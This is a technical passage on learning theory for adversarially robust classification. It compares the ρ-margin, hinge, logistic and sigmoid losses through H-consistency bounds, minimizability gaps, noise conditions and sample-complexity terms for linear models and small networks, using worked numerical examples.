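| ρ-margin, ρ = 0.109 | 0° | 0 | 0 |

Only the ρ-margin loss meets every condition. The first four losses favour large margins, so they turn the weight vector towards the long direction of the segments and leave the points nearest the horizontal axis vulnerable to perturbation. The convex loss max{0, 0.05 − t} has zero risk at 30°, but it isn't calibrated, and a margin of 0.05 is too small to withstand a perturbation of 0.1.

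The shifted sigmoid is a better example of a calibrated but inconsistent loss than the shifted ramp, which Awasthi and colleagues present as one. The sigmoid passes the corrected calibration test and still has a robust error of 7.8%. The ramp's reported risk matches that of the version shifted by 0.2, which fails the test.

The success of the ρ-margin loss depends on setting ρ to the margin of the best model, which a learner would not know in advance, and on leaving out the supremum. The supremum-based version subtracts 0.1 from every margin, so the horizontal weight vector has worst-case margins of only 0.009 and a loss of 1 − 0.009/0.109 = 0.92 on every point. A weight vector at about 45° has the lowest supremum-based risk of any direction, 0.11, but its robust error is about 3.3%. Every direction with zero robust error has a supremum-based risk of at least 0.137.

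This calculation contradicts a published theorem by Awasthi and colleagues. They state that the supremum-based ρ-margin loss is consistent for any symmetric class if the lowest robust error in the class is zero and some model in the class attains the lowest *ordinary* ρ-margin risk of any function. Both conditions hold here, since the horizontal weight vector has robust error 0 and ordinary ρ-margin risk 0, but the loss is not consistent. The condition should use the supremum-based risk instead. If that risk can be brought arbitrarily close to zero within the class, consistency follows because the robust error never exceeds it. On the segments, this requires ρ to be at most 0.009.

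*A Finer Calibration Analysis* uses the same condition, so its consistency result for the supremum-based ρ-margin loss needs the same correction. The calibration results in both papers are unaffected.

### What is left after perfect training

The 2022 bounds avoid these conditions by keeping the gaps in the formula. Suppose that B ≥ ρ for linear models, or ΛB ≥ ρ for networks, so that the explicit ρ-margin bound has no factor greater than 1. It then reduces to "robust error ≤ ρ-margin risk". Subtracting the lowest robust error in H from both sides gives

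robust estimation error ≤ ρ-margin estimation error + remainder,

where

remainder = lowest ρ-margin risk in H − lowest robust error in H.

The remainder also equals the ρ-margin gap minus the robust gap. It is never negative, and the bound reduces to it when training exactly minimizes the ρ-margin risk. The remainder is zero over all measurable functions, because the lowest ρ-margin risk equals the lowest robust risk in that class, but it can be large in the linear and network classes.

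### A two-point example

The remainder can be as large as ½ on data with no label noise, as the following example, constructed for this reference, shows. The input is either 0.2 with label +1 or −0.2 with label −1, with equal probability. Let γ = 0.1 and W = B = ρ = 1. The balls around the two inputs don't overlap, and the linear model h(x) = x has worst-case margin 0.1 at both, so its robust error is 0.

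Its ρ-margin risk is 0.9, because a margin of 0.1 is far below ρ. The constant function 1 has loss 0 at one input and loss 1 at the other, so its ρ-margin risk is only 0.5. No linear model does better. For w ≥ 0, the worst-case margins are 0.1w + b and 0.1w − b, which sum to at most 0.2, and a negative w only makes them smaller. If both margins are positive, the risk is at least 0.9. If either is not positive, that input alone contributes 0.5. So every minimiser of the ρ-margin risk gets one of the two inputs wrong and has a robust error of ½.

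The next table compares this with the other supremum-based losses, using k = 1 for the sigmoid loss.

| Loss | h(x) = x | h(x) = x + 0.5 | h(x) = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial zero-one | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ρ-margin | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Hinge | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Logistic | 0.930 | 0.974 | 1.173 |
| Sigmoid | 0.900 | 0.921 | 1 |

The logistic loss has a single minimiser, h(x) = x, which is robust. For any fixed w, strict convexity makes b = 0 the best bias, and the loss then falls as w grows. The sigmoid loss has the same minimiser. The hinge loss reaches its minimum risk of 0.9 at w = 1 with any b between −0.9 and 0.9, but only the models with |b| < 0.1 are robust. An accurate learner may or may not find a robust model with the hinge loss, and will not find one with the ρ-margin loss.

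The example reverses the ranking from the coin-flip input, where the ρ-margin loss succeeded and the other three failed. It also shows that, without the gap terms, if a non-decreasing function f satisfied "robust estimation error ≤ f(ρ-margin estimation error)" on every distribution, f(0) would have to be at least ½. Awasthi and colleagues obtained the same useless value for convex losses.

The gap terms distinguish the losses. On the coin-flip input both gaps are zero, so a bound for a convex loss fails even with the gaps included. In the two-point example the ρ-margin gap is ½, because at each input some constant model has conditional risk 0, but no single model has overall risk below ½. The robust gap is zero. The class-specific bound then allows a robust estimation error of 0 + ½ − 0 = ½, which is exactly the error of the minimiser. So the bound is correct and tight here, but it does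 not guarantee that training works.

### How steep the model must be

A linear model with larger weights can go from a negative to a positive score over a shorter distance. In the two-point example, h(x) = Wx has worst-case margin 0.1W at both inputs and ρ-margin risk 1 − 0.1W/ρ for W ≤ 10ρ. This risk is below ½ when W exceeds 5ρ. The robust error here can only be 0, ½ or 1 and never exceeds the ρ-margin risk, so any model with ρ-margin risk below ½ has robust error 0. Minimizing the ρ-margin loss therefore gives robust error 0 when W > 5ρ.

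Choosing ρ no larger than B, as recommended, doesn't ensure this. With W = B = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the factor in the bound is 1, but h(x) = x has a ρ-margin risk of 0.8, while a constant has a risk of 0.5. h(x) = x has a lower risk than the constant only when ρ is below 0.2. The lowest risk is 0.33 at ρ = 0.15 and zero at ρ = 0.1.

For networks, ΛW takes the place of W if the bias limit is at least 0.1W. Two hidden units with input weights W and −W, output weights Λ/2 and −Λ/2, and a shared bias of 0.1W are both active between −0.1 and 0.1, where the network computes ΛWx. Its worst-case margins are 0.1ΛW, so the ρ-margin loss recovers once ΛW > 5ρ, when this network's loss falls below ½. With no bias, only one unit is active on each side of the origin, so the slope is halved and the pair's loss falls below ½ only if ΛW > 10ρ.

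No fixed limit on the weights is enough for every distribution. If the two inputs move to γ + d and −(γ + d), for a small d > 0, the worst-case margins of a robust linear model add up to at most 2Wd, so its ρ-margin risk is at least 1 − Wd/ρ. The constant B has risk 1 − min{B, ρ}/(2ρ), which is lower whenever Wd < min{B, ρ}/2. With B = ρ = 1 and W = 100, for example, this happens when d is below 0.005. The same argument works for networks with ΛW and ΛB in place of W and B. So for every choice of W, B, Λ and ρ, the ρ-margin loss has no useful bound without gap terms.

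A small bias limit can make every minimiser of the ρ-margin loss robust while making the bound worse. In the original example, let W = ρ = 1 and B = 0.05. The lowest ρ-margin risk is then 0.9, and every minimiser has w = 1 and |b| ≤ 0.05 and is therefore robust. But the ρ-margin gap is 0.05 and the distribution-free factor is 1/0.05 = 20, so the bound on the robust estimation error is 1. The smaller factor for inputs at distance 0.2 from the origin, 1/0.15, lowers the bound to 0.33, which is enough on these data to prove that the robust error is zero.

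### The case for keeping the gap

Mao, Mohri and Zhong, who helped to develop these bounds, defend the gap by comparing it with the surrogate's approximation error, which excess error bounds retain even after perfect training. For an ordinary margin loss, the gap is never larger than this approximation error. The lowest risk over all functions is the average of the best conditional risks over all functions, and the best conditional risks in H are at least as high. Hence

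M(H) = R(H) − E[C(H, x)] ≤ R(H) − R(all).

With an adversary, this inequality can fail. In the earlier example of two points with overlapping balls, the class of all measurable functions has approximation error 0 and a gap of ½. A version of the argument survives for the remainder, though. Since the remainder is zero over all measurable functions, for B ≥ ρ

remainder = ρ-margin approximation error − robust approximation error.

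The remainder is therefore never larger than the ρ-margin approximation error, and it may be much smaller. Suppose that the inputs −0.8, 0 and 0.8 are equally likely and have labels −1, +1 and −1, with γ = 0.1 and B = ρ = 1. A measurable function can classify all three robustly, but every linear model gets at least one wrong. The constant −1 has a robust error and a ρ-margin risk of ⅓, both the lowest in the class, so the approximation error is ⅓ for either loss and the remainder is zero. The class-specific bound then guarantees that a linear model with the lowest ρ-margin risk in the class also has the lowest robust error, while the approximation-error bound of Frank and Niles-Weed still allows such a model a robust estimation error of ⅓.

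Defenders also note that the gap is the same for every model in the class, so it doesn't affect a comparison between two models trained with the same loss. Each loss and each value of ρ has its own gap, so comparisons across losses or values of ρ are affected. A designer can therefore reduce the gap by changing ρ or the class.

The gap vanishes when the supremum-based ρ-margin risk can come arbitrarily close to zero in the class. It can also vanish with label noise. For B ≥ ρ, the gap is zero if a single model has a worst-case margin of at least ρ for the more likely label at every input. In the two-point example, let each label be wrong with probability 0.1 and let W = 10. The model h(x) = 10x then has a worst-case margin of 1 for the more likely label at both inputs. Its robust error and ρ-margin risk are both 0.1, the lowest possible. A ρ-margin estimation error of 0.02 therefore guarantees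 a robust estimation error of at most 0.02. The 2021 conditions that require a robust error of zero do not cover this case.

Between these extremes, we can bound the remainder using a model h* in H with the lowest robust error. Its ρ-margin loss and adversarial zero-one loss differ only on examples whose worst-case margin is strictly between 0 and ρ, and there they differ by less than 1. So the remainder is at most the probability of such examples. If they make up 4% of the data, the remainder is at most 0.04.

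In the earlier example, the inputs are spread uniformly over 0.1 < |x| ≤ 1 and labelled by their sign, with γ = 0.1 and B = ρ = 1. The lowest robust error is zero for every W > 0, so the remainder equals the lowest ρ-margin risk, and any model's ρ-margin risk is an upper bound on it.

| W | ρ-margin risk of h(x) = Wx | Upper limit on the remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.5 (from the constant 1) |
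| 2 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| 50 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Data that thin out near the decision boundary give smaller values, and data that crowd just beyond distance γ from it give larger ones.

A learner can't calculate the remainder exactly, because that requires knowing the lowest robust error in the class. But the remainder is at most the lowest ρ-margin risk, which is at most the ρ-margin risk of the trained model. If that risk is 0.05, the robust error and the remainder are both at most 0.05, so the gap is not a concern.

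A high ρ-margin risk is harder to interpret. A constant model has ρ-margin risk 0.5 both in the two-point example and when every label is a fair coin flip. With coin-flip labels, its robust error of 0.5 is the best possible. In the two-point example, a perfectly robust model exists, but training on this loss has led away from it. The bound holds in both cases, but we can't distinguish them by the ρ-margin risk alone.

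The gap therefore limits where the guarantee is useful but doesn't empty it. The guarantee is strong when the best robust model has few worst-case margins between 0 and ρ, and it may be worthless when most margins fall in that range. In that case, the impossibility theorem for convex losses is no reason to prefer the ρ-margin loss. In the noise-free two-point example, the logistic loss is the better choice.

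## When convex losses are acceptable for linear models and networks

The impossibility theorem for convex losses uses an input whose label is equally likely to be either class. The Massart noise condition excludes such inputs by requiring η(x) to be at least β away from ½. Awasthi and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under this condition, the supremum-based hinge and sigmoid losses have useful H-consistency bounds for both linear models and one-hidden-layer networks.

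### How low noise restores a bound

Let +1 be the more likely label at x, with probability t, and let L and U be a model's lowest and highest scores on the ball around x. For a convex, non-increasing loss Φ, the conditional surrogate risk satisfies

tΦ(L) + (1 − t)Φ(−U) ≥ Φ(tL − (1 − t)U).

If the model straddles zero, then L ≤ 0 ≤ U, and the argument on the right is at most 0. If the model is robustly wrong, then L ≤ U < 0, and the argument is at most (2t − 1)U, which is also at most 0. So every model that isn't robustly right at x has conditional risk at least Φ(0).

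For the hinge loss, Φ(0) = 1. The constant model with score min{B, 1} has a conditional risk of 1 − (2t − 1) min{B, 1}, and the best linear model does at least as well. A mistake of either kind therefore has a hinge regret of at least

(2t − 1) min{B, 1}.

The robust regret is 2t − 1 for a robustly wrong model and t for a straddling one. Straddling is the worse case, and there the robust regret is at most t/(2t − 1) times the hinge regret, divided by min{B, 1}. The ratio t/(2t − 1) is infinite at t = ½ and falls to 1 at t = 1. Under the noise condition t is at least ½ + β, so the ratio is at most (1 + 2β)/(4β). Averaging over inputs gives, for every linear model,

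robust estimation error ≤ (1 + 2β)/(4β) × (hinge estimation error + hinge gap) / min{B, 1} − robust gap.

For the sigmoid loss, tanh(kB) replaces min{B, 1}. That loss isn't convex, but its values at t and −t sum to 2, which again makes the conditional risk of any mistake at least 1. For networks, ΛB replaces B in both bounds, because the class includes a network that outputs ΛB at every input.

Awasthi and colleagues give no adversarial bound of this kind for the logistic loss, but the same steps produce one. Its factor is (½ + β) divided by the difference between Φ(0) and the lowest conditional risk of a constant score at t = ½ + β. The table uses B = 1 and k = 1, so the hinge column equals (1 + 2β)/(4β).

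| β | Less likely label has probability at most | Hinge factor | Sigmoid factor | Logistic factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1.31 | 1.82 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.97 | 4.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 | 3.94 | 20.7 |
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.22 | 76.1 |

The factors cannot be smaller. Suppose all the data is at the origin with η = 0.6, so that β = 0.1, and B = 1. The zero function has hinge risk 1 and robust error 1, while the constant 1 has hinge risk 0.8 and robust error 0.4. The robust errors differ by 0.6 and the hinge risks by 0.2, a ratio of exactly 3.

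The bound loosens only slightly if a few noisy inputs violate the condition. If the condition fails on a fraction δ of the inputs, the robust regret at each of them is below ½ + β, so the right side of the bound grows by at most (½ + β)δ. With β = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the increase is at most 0.012.

The hinge factor is much smaller than in Frank's bound for all measurable functions (3 instead of 13.1 at β = 0.1). But Frank's bound has no gap terms, and it imposes the noise condition on the data after an optimal attack. The class-specific bound imposes the condition on the original data, where it is easier to satisfy, but the next example shows that the condition can hold even when the bound is uninformative.

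### Certain labels and overlapping balls

In the earlier example of two points with overlapping balls, now with the labels swapped, the equally likely inputs are 0 with label +1 and 0.1 with label −1, with γ = 0.1 and B = 1. There is no label noise, so β = ½ and the hinge factor is 1.

The lowest robust error is ½, which the constant function 1 attains. Both balls contain 0.05, so the two worst-case margins of any function add up to at most 0, and the lowest hinge risk is 1. The zero function attains this hinge risk, but its robust error is 1.

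With the hinge loss, the learner can avoid this mistake, since every constant between −1 and 1 also has hinge risk 1. But the logistic loss is strictly convex, so both worst-case margins must be 0 at the minimum, and every minimiser, linear or network, has robust error 1.

The bound still holds because the gaps account for the failure. At each input separately, the constant with the correct sign has a hinge loss of 0, so the hinge gap is 1, while the robust gap is ½. The bound therefore guarantees that a model that minimises the hinge risk exactly has a robust estimation error of at most 1 − ½ = ½, which the zero function attains.

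Low noise at the original inputs is therefore not enough for convex losses, because the attack can make both labels equally likely even when the label at each original input is certain. The ρ-margin loss with ρ = 1 succeeds on these data, where its lowest risk is ½. The robust error never exceeds the ρ-margin risk, and ½ is the only robust error below 1 that is possible here, so every model with a ρ-margin risk below 1, including every minimiser, has robust error ½.

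### Noisy labels and separate balls

Disjoint balls are enough for the analysis over all measurable functions, but not for linear models. Suppose we now flip each label with probability κ < ½ in the earlier example, where the inputs −0.2 and 0.2 are labelled by their sign and γ = 0.1. No attack can move the two inputs to the same point, so β = ½ − κ both before and after an optimal attack. The model h(x) = x has robust error κ, the lowest possible.

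For a linear model wx + b with w ≥ 0, the worst-case margin is 0.1w on an unflipped label and −0.3w on a flipped one, plus or minus b. The bias cancels in the average, which is

(1 − κ) × 0.1w − κ × 0.3w = (0.1 − 0.4κ)w.

If κ is at least 0.25, this average is at most 0, and for negative w it is always negative. The surrogate risk is then at least Φ(0) by convexity. The zero function attains this value, so it minimises every supremum-based convex loss over the linear class, however large W is.

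At κ = 0.3, the zero function is the only minimiser of the logistic risk. Its robust error is 1, although 0.3 is attainable. The minimisers of the hinge risk are the constant functions between −1 and 1, which all have robust error ½ except the zero function. The class-specific bound is again correct but useless. With B = 1, the hinge gap is 0.4 and the factor at β = 0.2 is 1.75, so the bound allows a robust estimation error as high as 0.7.

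The calculation extends to any number of dimensions. By Jensen's inequality, the surrogate risk of a linear model is at least Φ evaluated at its average worst-case margin,

w·E[yx] + bE[y] − γ‖w‖_q.

When the two labels are equally common, E[y] = 0, and Hölder's inequality bounds the average worst-case margin by ‖w‖_q (‖E[yx]‖ − γ). If ‖E[yx]‖ is at most γ, no linear model has a lower expected supremum-based convex loss than the zero function. Since E[yx] is half the difference between the average positive input and the average negative input, we can check this condition without estimating η(x). If the averages are no more than 2γ apart, training a linear model on balanced data with such a loss is pointless. If they are farther apart, training may still fail.

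The trouble is that a convex loss charges more for a flipped label as the score rises, and a linear model cannot have a high score at the near edge of a ball without having a higher one at the far edge. A network can level off. Consider

h(x) = (20x − 1)₊ − 2(10x − 1)₊ − (−20x − 1)₊ + 2(−10x − 1)₊.

This network has four hidden units with a shared bias of −1 and belongs to the class with Λ = 6, W = 20 and B = 1. It equals 1 for all x ≥ 0.1 and −1 for all x ≤ −0.1. Its conditional hinge risk is 2κ at both inputs, the lowest possible, so the hinge gap is zero. At κ = 0.3, a hinge estimation error of 0.02 now guarantees a robust estimation error of at most 0.035.

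The next table gives the robust error after perfect training when κ = 0.3. The linear class has W = 10 and B = 1, and the ρ-margin loss has ρ = 1.

| Model class | Hinge | Logistic | ρ-margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.5 or 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Network with Λ = 6, W = 20, B = 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The same loss on the same data is therefore acceptable for one class but not the other. The ρ-margin loss works for the linear class because W = 10 allows a slope steep enough for a worst-case margin of 1, and because the loss on a flipped label never exceeds 1, however large the score.

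### Guarantees relative to the best halfspace

Convex losses can also have weaker guarantees, which limit the robust error to a multiple of the lowest attainable value. Let OPT be the lowest robust error of any halfspace, meaning a linear classifier (in the results below, one without a bias). In the example with inputs ±0.2, OPT = κ. The model h(x) = 10x has hinge loss 0 on unflipped labels and 4 on flipped ones, so its hinge risk is 4κ. Any minimiser of the hinge risk therefore has a hinge risk of at most 4κ, and its robust error is no higher than its hinge risk. With κ = 0.01, minimising the hinge loss guarantees a robust error of at most 0.04.

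This does not contradict the impossibility theorem, which rules out bounds that bring the robust *estimation* error to zero on every distribution. A bound of 4 × OPT may leave an estimation error of 3 × OPT after perfect training. If an input's label is a coin flip, OPT is ½, so the bound allows any robust error. In the example, the bound becomes vacuous at κ = 0.25, where the zero function becomes the minimizer.

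*Provable Robustness of Adversarial Training for Learning Halfspaces with Noise* (Zou, Frei and Gu, 2021) develops this idea into a guarantee for an actual training procedure. At each step, the procedure uses the exact formula for linear models to find the worst perturbation of every example, then takes a gradient step on the perturbed examples. The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the labels depend on the inputs.

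The proof compares the trained model with the best robust halfspace, scaled up by a factor a. Each example that this halfspace gets wrong has a loss at most proportional to a. Examples that it classifies robustly by a small margin have a loss of up to Φ(0) each, and those with a larger margin have almost no loss once a is large. Raising a therefore increases the loss on mistakes but reduces it on examples with a larger margin. The best choice of a and the final rate both depend on how many inputs lie near the boundary.

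| Loss | Assumption on the inputs | Norm | Robust error, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | At least γ₀ from the best boundary, with γ = (1 − ν)γ₀ | p ≥ 2 | OPT/(νγ₀) |
| Cross-entropy | Spread out in every direction | p = 2 | √OPT |
| Cross-entropy | Spread out in every direction | p = ∞ | d^(1/4) √OPT + d^(1/2) OPT |
| Sigmoidal | Spread out, centred and scaled, with γ and ordinary error small | p = 2 | OPT |
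| Sigmoidal | Spread out, centred and scaled, with γ and ordinary error small | p = ∞ | d^(1/4) OPT at worst |

Cross-entropy is the logistic loss with natural logarithms, and d is the number of input coordinates. "Spread out" means that the projection of the inputs onto any plane has a density bounded above everywhere and bounded below near the origin.

The first row is the most useful for data with a clear boundary. If every input is at least 0.2 from the boundary and γ = 0.1, then ν = ½ and the factor is 10, before constants and logarithms. The resulting guarantee may be good when OPT = 0.001 but is vacuous when OPT = 0.1. The margin requirement also applies to mislabeled examples, which must lie far from the boundary on the wrong side.

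The square-root rates are weaker. Even if the hidden constant is 1, an OPT of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.1. For p = 2, Zou and colleagues require inputs of length at most 1 and density limits that do not depend on d, but these requirements conflict in high dimensions. The squared coordinates of such an input sum to at most 1, so at least one coordinate has a mean square of at most 1/d, and the inputs cluster near zero in that direction. The upper limit on the density must then grow at least in proportion to √d, which makes the constant in the rate depend on the dimension.

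The sigmoidal loss in the last two rows is e^(−z/σ) for positive margins z and 2 − e^(z/σ) otherwise, with σ set to the perturbation size. Its values at z and −z add up to 2, so it is one of the symmetric losses that have no useful distribution-free H-consistency bound, yet its guarantee here is better than that of cross-entropy. The two kinds of theory can rank losses differently because distribution-free H-consistency bounds concern reaching the exact optimum on all data, while the guarantees here concern reaching a constant multiple of it on well-behaved data.

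However, the theorem requires stricter conditions. For p = ∞, γ can be at most of order d^(−3/4), and the ordinary error of the best robust halfspace can be at most of order γ/d. A 32 by 32 colour image has d = 3,072 values, so, ignoring constants, the theorem covers perturbations up to about 0.0024 and ordinary error rates up to about one in a million.

### Cancelling the cost of flipped labels

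If every label is flipped with the same probability κ, a modified convex loss can come arbitrarily close to the lowest robust error. Montasser, Goel and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise*, assume that some halfspace separates the unflipped data with every input farther than m from its boundary. They minimise the average of

φ(s) = (1 − λ)(1 − s/m) for s ≤ m, and λ(1 − s/m) for s > m,

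where s is the ordinary margin, the weights satisfy ‖w‖_q ≤ 1, and λ is slightly larger than κ. With λ = 0 this is a rescaled hinge loss. With λ > 0 the loss continues to fall beyond m, so a confident correct score earns a small reward.

When λ = κ, this reward exactly offsets the growing loss on flipped labels. Raising a score beyond m lowers the loss at the rate λ/m if the label is unflipped (probability 1 − κ) and raises it at the rate (1 − λ)/m if the label is flipped (probability κ). The expected loss is then flat beyond m, much like the ρ-margin loss beyond ρ.

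The example with inputs ±0.2 and κ = 0.3, where the ordinary convex losses choose the zero function, shows this effect. Let m = 0.15 and λ = 0.3, and let the models be wx with |w| ≤ 1. The zero function has an expected loss of 0.7, while h(x) = x attains the minimum of 0.42. All the minimisers have w ≥ 0.75 and a robust error of 0.3.

Montasser and colleagues prove that a standard gradient method finds, in polynomial time, a halfspace whose error under perturbations of size m/2 is at most κ + ε. They add that the ½ can be replaced by any constant fraction below 1. They state their summary theorem for the full radius m, but their detailed argument does not prove it for that radius.

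The impossibility theorem does not apply to this result because the result assumes that the flip probability is below ½ and the same everywhere, that the loss is tuned to it, and that the data have a wider margin than the perturbations the trained model must withstand. The cancellation requires the uniform rate. Under Massart noise, some inputs can have fewer flipped labels than others, and at a cleaner input the expected loss with λ > κ keeps falling as the score grows. The learner may then rotate the boundary to increase scores there, even if this makes predictions worse on other inputs.

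Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, overcome this problem for the ordinary zero-one loss. They divide each update by |w·x| + m, where m is the margin, which gives more weight to examples near the current boundary. Their algorithm reaches an error of κ + ε with about 1/(m²ε²) examples, where κ is now the highest flip probability at any input. The previous best efficient method for finding a halfspace with that error needed about 1/(m⁴ε³). For m = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 40,000 examples instead of 80 million.

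An error of κ can be far above the optimum, which is the average flip probability. If a tenth of the inputs have their labels flipped with probability κ = 0.3 and the rest have clean labels, the best halfspace has error 0.03. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that a large family of efficient algorithms cannot do better than κ in general. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion for halfspaces without a margin, under a widely believed cryptographic assumption.

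Minimising the hinge risk over linear models is a convex problem that can be solved efficiently. If the hinge loss's minimizability gap were small whenever the labels have Massart noise, the ordinary hinge bound would make this an efficient way to find nearly the best halfspace. If the hardness evidence is right, no such method exists, so the gap must be substantial on some data with Massart noise, even without an adversary. A sharper analysis of the factor (1 + 2β)/(4β) would not reduce this gap.

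### Model margin noise

Massart's condition is strict, and statisticians often replace it with Tsybakov's. That condition allows labels close to a coin flip but limits how common they are. For some constant C and some α between 0 and 1, it requires for every t > 0

P(|2η(x) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ C t^(α/(1 − α)).

Mohri and Zhong (2025), in *Beyond Tsybakov*, weaken it further by counting only the inputs where a model predicts the wrong label. Their model margin μ(h, x) is the probability of the more likely label minus the probability of the label that h predicts. It is 0 where h is right and |2η(x) − 1| where h is wrong. Model margin noise requires, for every h in H,

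P(0 < μ(h, x) ≤ t) ≤ C t^(α/(1 − α)).

The noise condition improves the rate for smooth losses such as the logistic loss. For these losses, the zero-one regret at an input is at most proportional to the square root of the surrogate regret, which normally gives a square-root bound overall. But only inputs where h is wrong contribute, and under the noise condition their total probability shrinks as the error of h approaches the optimum. Together, these facts give an exponent of 1/(2 − α) instead of ½. This result requires the lowest zero-one error in H to equal the lowest of any function. The surrogate gap remains in the bound.

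| α | Exponent for the logistic loss | Bound when the surrogate term is 0.0001 and constants are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 2/3 | 0.0022 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0001 |

The hinge loss already has a linear bound for the ordinary zero-one loss, so the condition doesn't improve its exponent.

To show that their condition is weaker than Tsybakov's, Mohri and Zhong use a class with a single member, which predicts the best label everywhere. Its model margin is always 0, so the condition holds however noisy the labels are. The linear and network classes leave much less room. Both contain a positive and a negative constant, and wherever η(x) ≠ ½, one of the two predicts the wrong label. Applying the condition to both constants and adding the results gives

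P(0 < |2η(x) − 1| ≤ t) ≤ 2C t^(α/(1 − α)).

This is Tsybakov's condition with twice the constant, except that it ignores inputs where η(x) is exactly ½. Ignoring them is right for the ordinary zero-one loss, because both predictions are equally good there.

Mohri and Zhong prove their bounds only for ordinary classification, with two or more labels. The adversarial loss would need a different condition, because convex losses perform worst at inputs where both labels are equally likely. If all the data lie at one such input, every model has μ(h, x) = 0 and their condition holds for every α, but the convex losses still fail.

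## From a finite training set to a limit on robust error

The risks in the bounds so far are averages over the true distribution, which a learner can't observe. It has only N labelled examples and a training procedure that may not reach the lowest training loss. Robust accuracy can be much higher on the training examples than on new ones. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) cites a deep network trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 that reached about 96% accuracy on perturbed training images but only 47% on perturbed test images.

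### From training loss to robust error

Define the optimisation error of a trained model as its average ρ-margin loss on the training set minus the lowest such average in the class. (The ρ-margin loss here is always the supremum-based version.) A standard result in learning theory then connects training risk to true risk. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every model in H satisfies

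ρ-margin risk ≤ training ρ-margin risk + 2C + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2N)).

C is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses. Each example gets a random sign, and C is the highest correlation between the signs and the losses of any model in the class, averaged over all choices of signs, so a class with a large C can fit noise.

The best model in the class doesn't depend on the sample, so its training risk is unlikely to be far above its true risk. Combining the two facts gives

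surrogate estimation error ≤ optimisation error + 2C + 4√(ln(4/δ)/(2N)).

Call the last two terms together the sampling term. For B ≥ ρ, the H-consistency bound turns this into

robust estimation error ≤ optimisation error + sampling term + remainder,

where the remainder is, as before, the lowest ρ-margin risk in H minus the lowest robust error in H. Adding the robust approximation error gives a limit on the robust excess error. If B is below ρ, the factor ρ/B multiplies the optimisation error, the sampling term and the ρ-margin gap.

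The first inequality is enough to give an upper limit on the robust error. Since the robust error never exceeds the ρ-margin risk, it is at most the training ρ-margin risk plus 2C and a small confidence term. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020) call this a robust margin bound in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*. The longer argument is needed to bound how far the trained model is from the best one in its class, and it involves the lowest training risk and the remainder, which are both hard to measure.

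### Where the approximation error goes

An excess error bound can also start from the surrogate estimation error, but it needs the surrogate's approximation error as well, and that error goes inside the bounding function f:

target excess error ≤ f(surrogate estimation error + surrogate approximation error).

A class-specific bound without gaps leaves the approximation error outside, and it is the target's own:

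target excess error ≤ f(surrogate estimation error) + target approximation error.

Awasthi and colleagues called this a fundamental reason to study class-specific bounds. Suppose f(t) = √(2t) and both approximation errors are 0.01. After perfect training, the first bound still allows an excess error of 0.14, while the second allows 0.01. Awasthi and colleagues add that the second form makes surrogates easier to compare, because their functions f can be compared directly. In the first form, each surrogate also has its own approximation error.

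Both arguments leave out the minimizability gaps. When these are included, the surrogate gap appears inside f and can be as large as the approximation error it replaced. Each surrogate also has its own gap, so comparing surrogates by their functions f alone isn't enough.

For the ρ-margin loss with B ≥ ρ, the advantage disappears entirely. Since the remainder is the ρ-margin approximation error minus the robust one, adding the robust approximation error back gives

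robust excess error ≤ ρ-margin estimation error + ρ-margin approximation error,

which is exactly what the bound of Frank and Niles-Weed gives. The class-specific bound is better only when B < ρ, as in the earlier example with all the data at the origin.

### The sampling term for linear models

The ρ-margin loss changes by at most 1/ρ for each unit of margin, so C is at most 1/ρ times the complexity of the worst-case margins. The parts of a linear model's worst-case margin, y(w·x + b) − γ‖w‖_q, contribute separately, and for p = 2 the complexity is at most

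(W + B + γW/2)/√N.

The papers by Yin and by Awasthi, Frank and Mohri use linear models without a bias, but the same argument gives the B/√N term for the bias. The term γ‖w‖_q is the same for every example, so it can help fit random signs only through their average, and only when that average is negative. The perturbation therefore contributes only γW/2. For p = ∞, the first W becomes W√(2 ln(2d)), where d is the number of input coordinates.

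Awasthi, Frank and Mohri also prove that the complexity with an adversary is at least the complexity without one, and at least γW/(2√(2N)). The perturbation term is therefore correct up to a factor of √2.

The number of coordinates d matters much more if the designer limits a norm of the weights other than the dual norm. For perturbations in the ∞-norm, Yin and colleagues found that if the s-norm of w is at most W, the perturbation term unavoidably grows in proportion to γW d^(1 − 1/s)/√N. For images with 784 pixels and a limit on the 2-norm, the extra factor d^(1 − 1/s) is 28, which is the largest dual norm that a weight vector with 2-norm 1 can have. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri extended the result to all perturbation norms and recommend limiting the dual norm, as the linear class here does.

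Suppose p = 2, W = 10, B = ρ = 1, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The complexity is at most 11.5/√N, of which the perturbation contributes 0.5/√N. The whole sampling term is about 28.9/√N, which is 0.29 for ten thousand examples and 0.029 for a million. For the earlier data, with inputs spread uniformly over 0.1 < |x| ≤ 1 and labelled by their sign, the remainder is at most 0.056 and the robust approximation error is zero. With a million examples and an optimisation error of 0.01, the robust excess error is less than 0.095.

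Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) note in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* that robust learning of halfspaces needs essentially as many examples as ordinary learning. That number grows with d, whereas the norm-based term grows with W/ρ, so it is the better guide when there are few coordinates.

### The sampling term for networks

For networks with n hidden units and no bias, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri bound the complexity of the worst-case margins by

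ΛW(1 + γ)/√N × (1 + √(d(n + 1) ln 36)).

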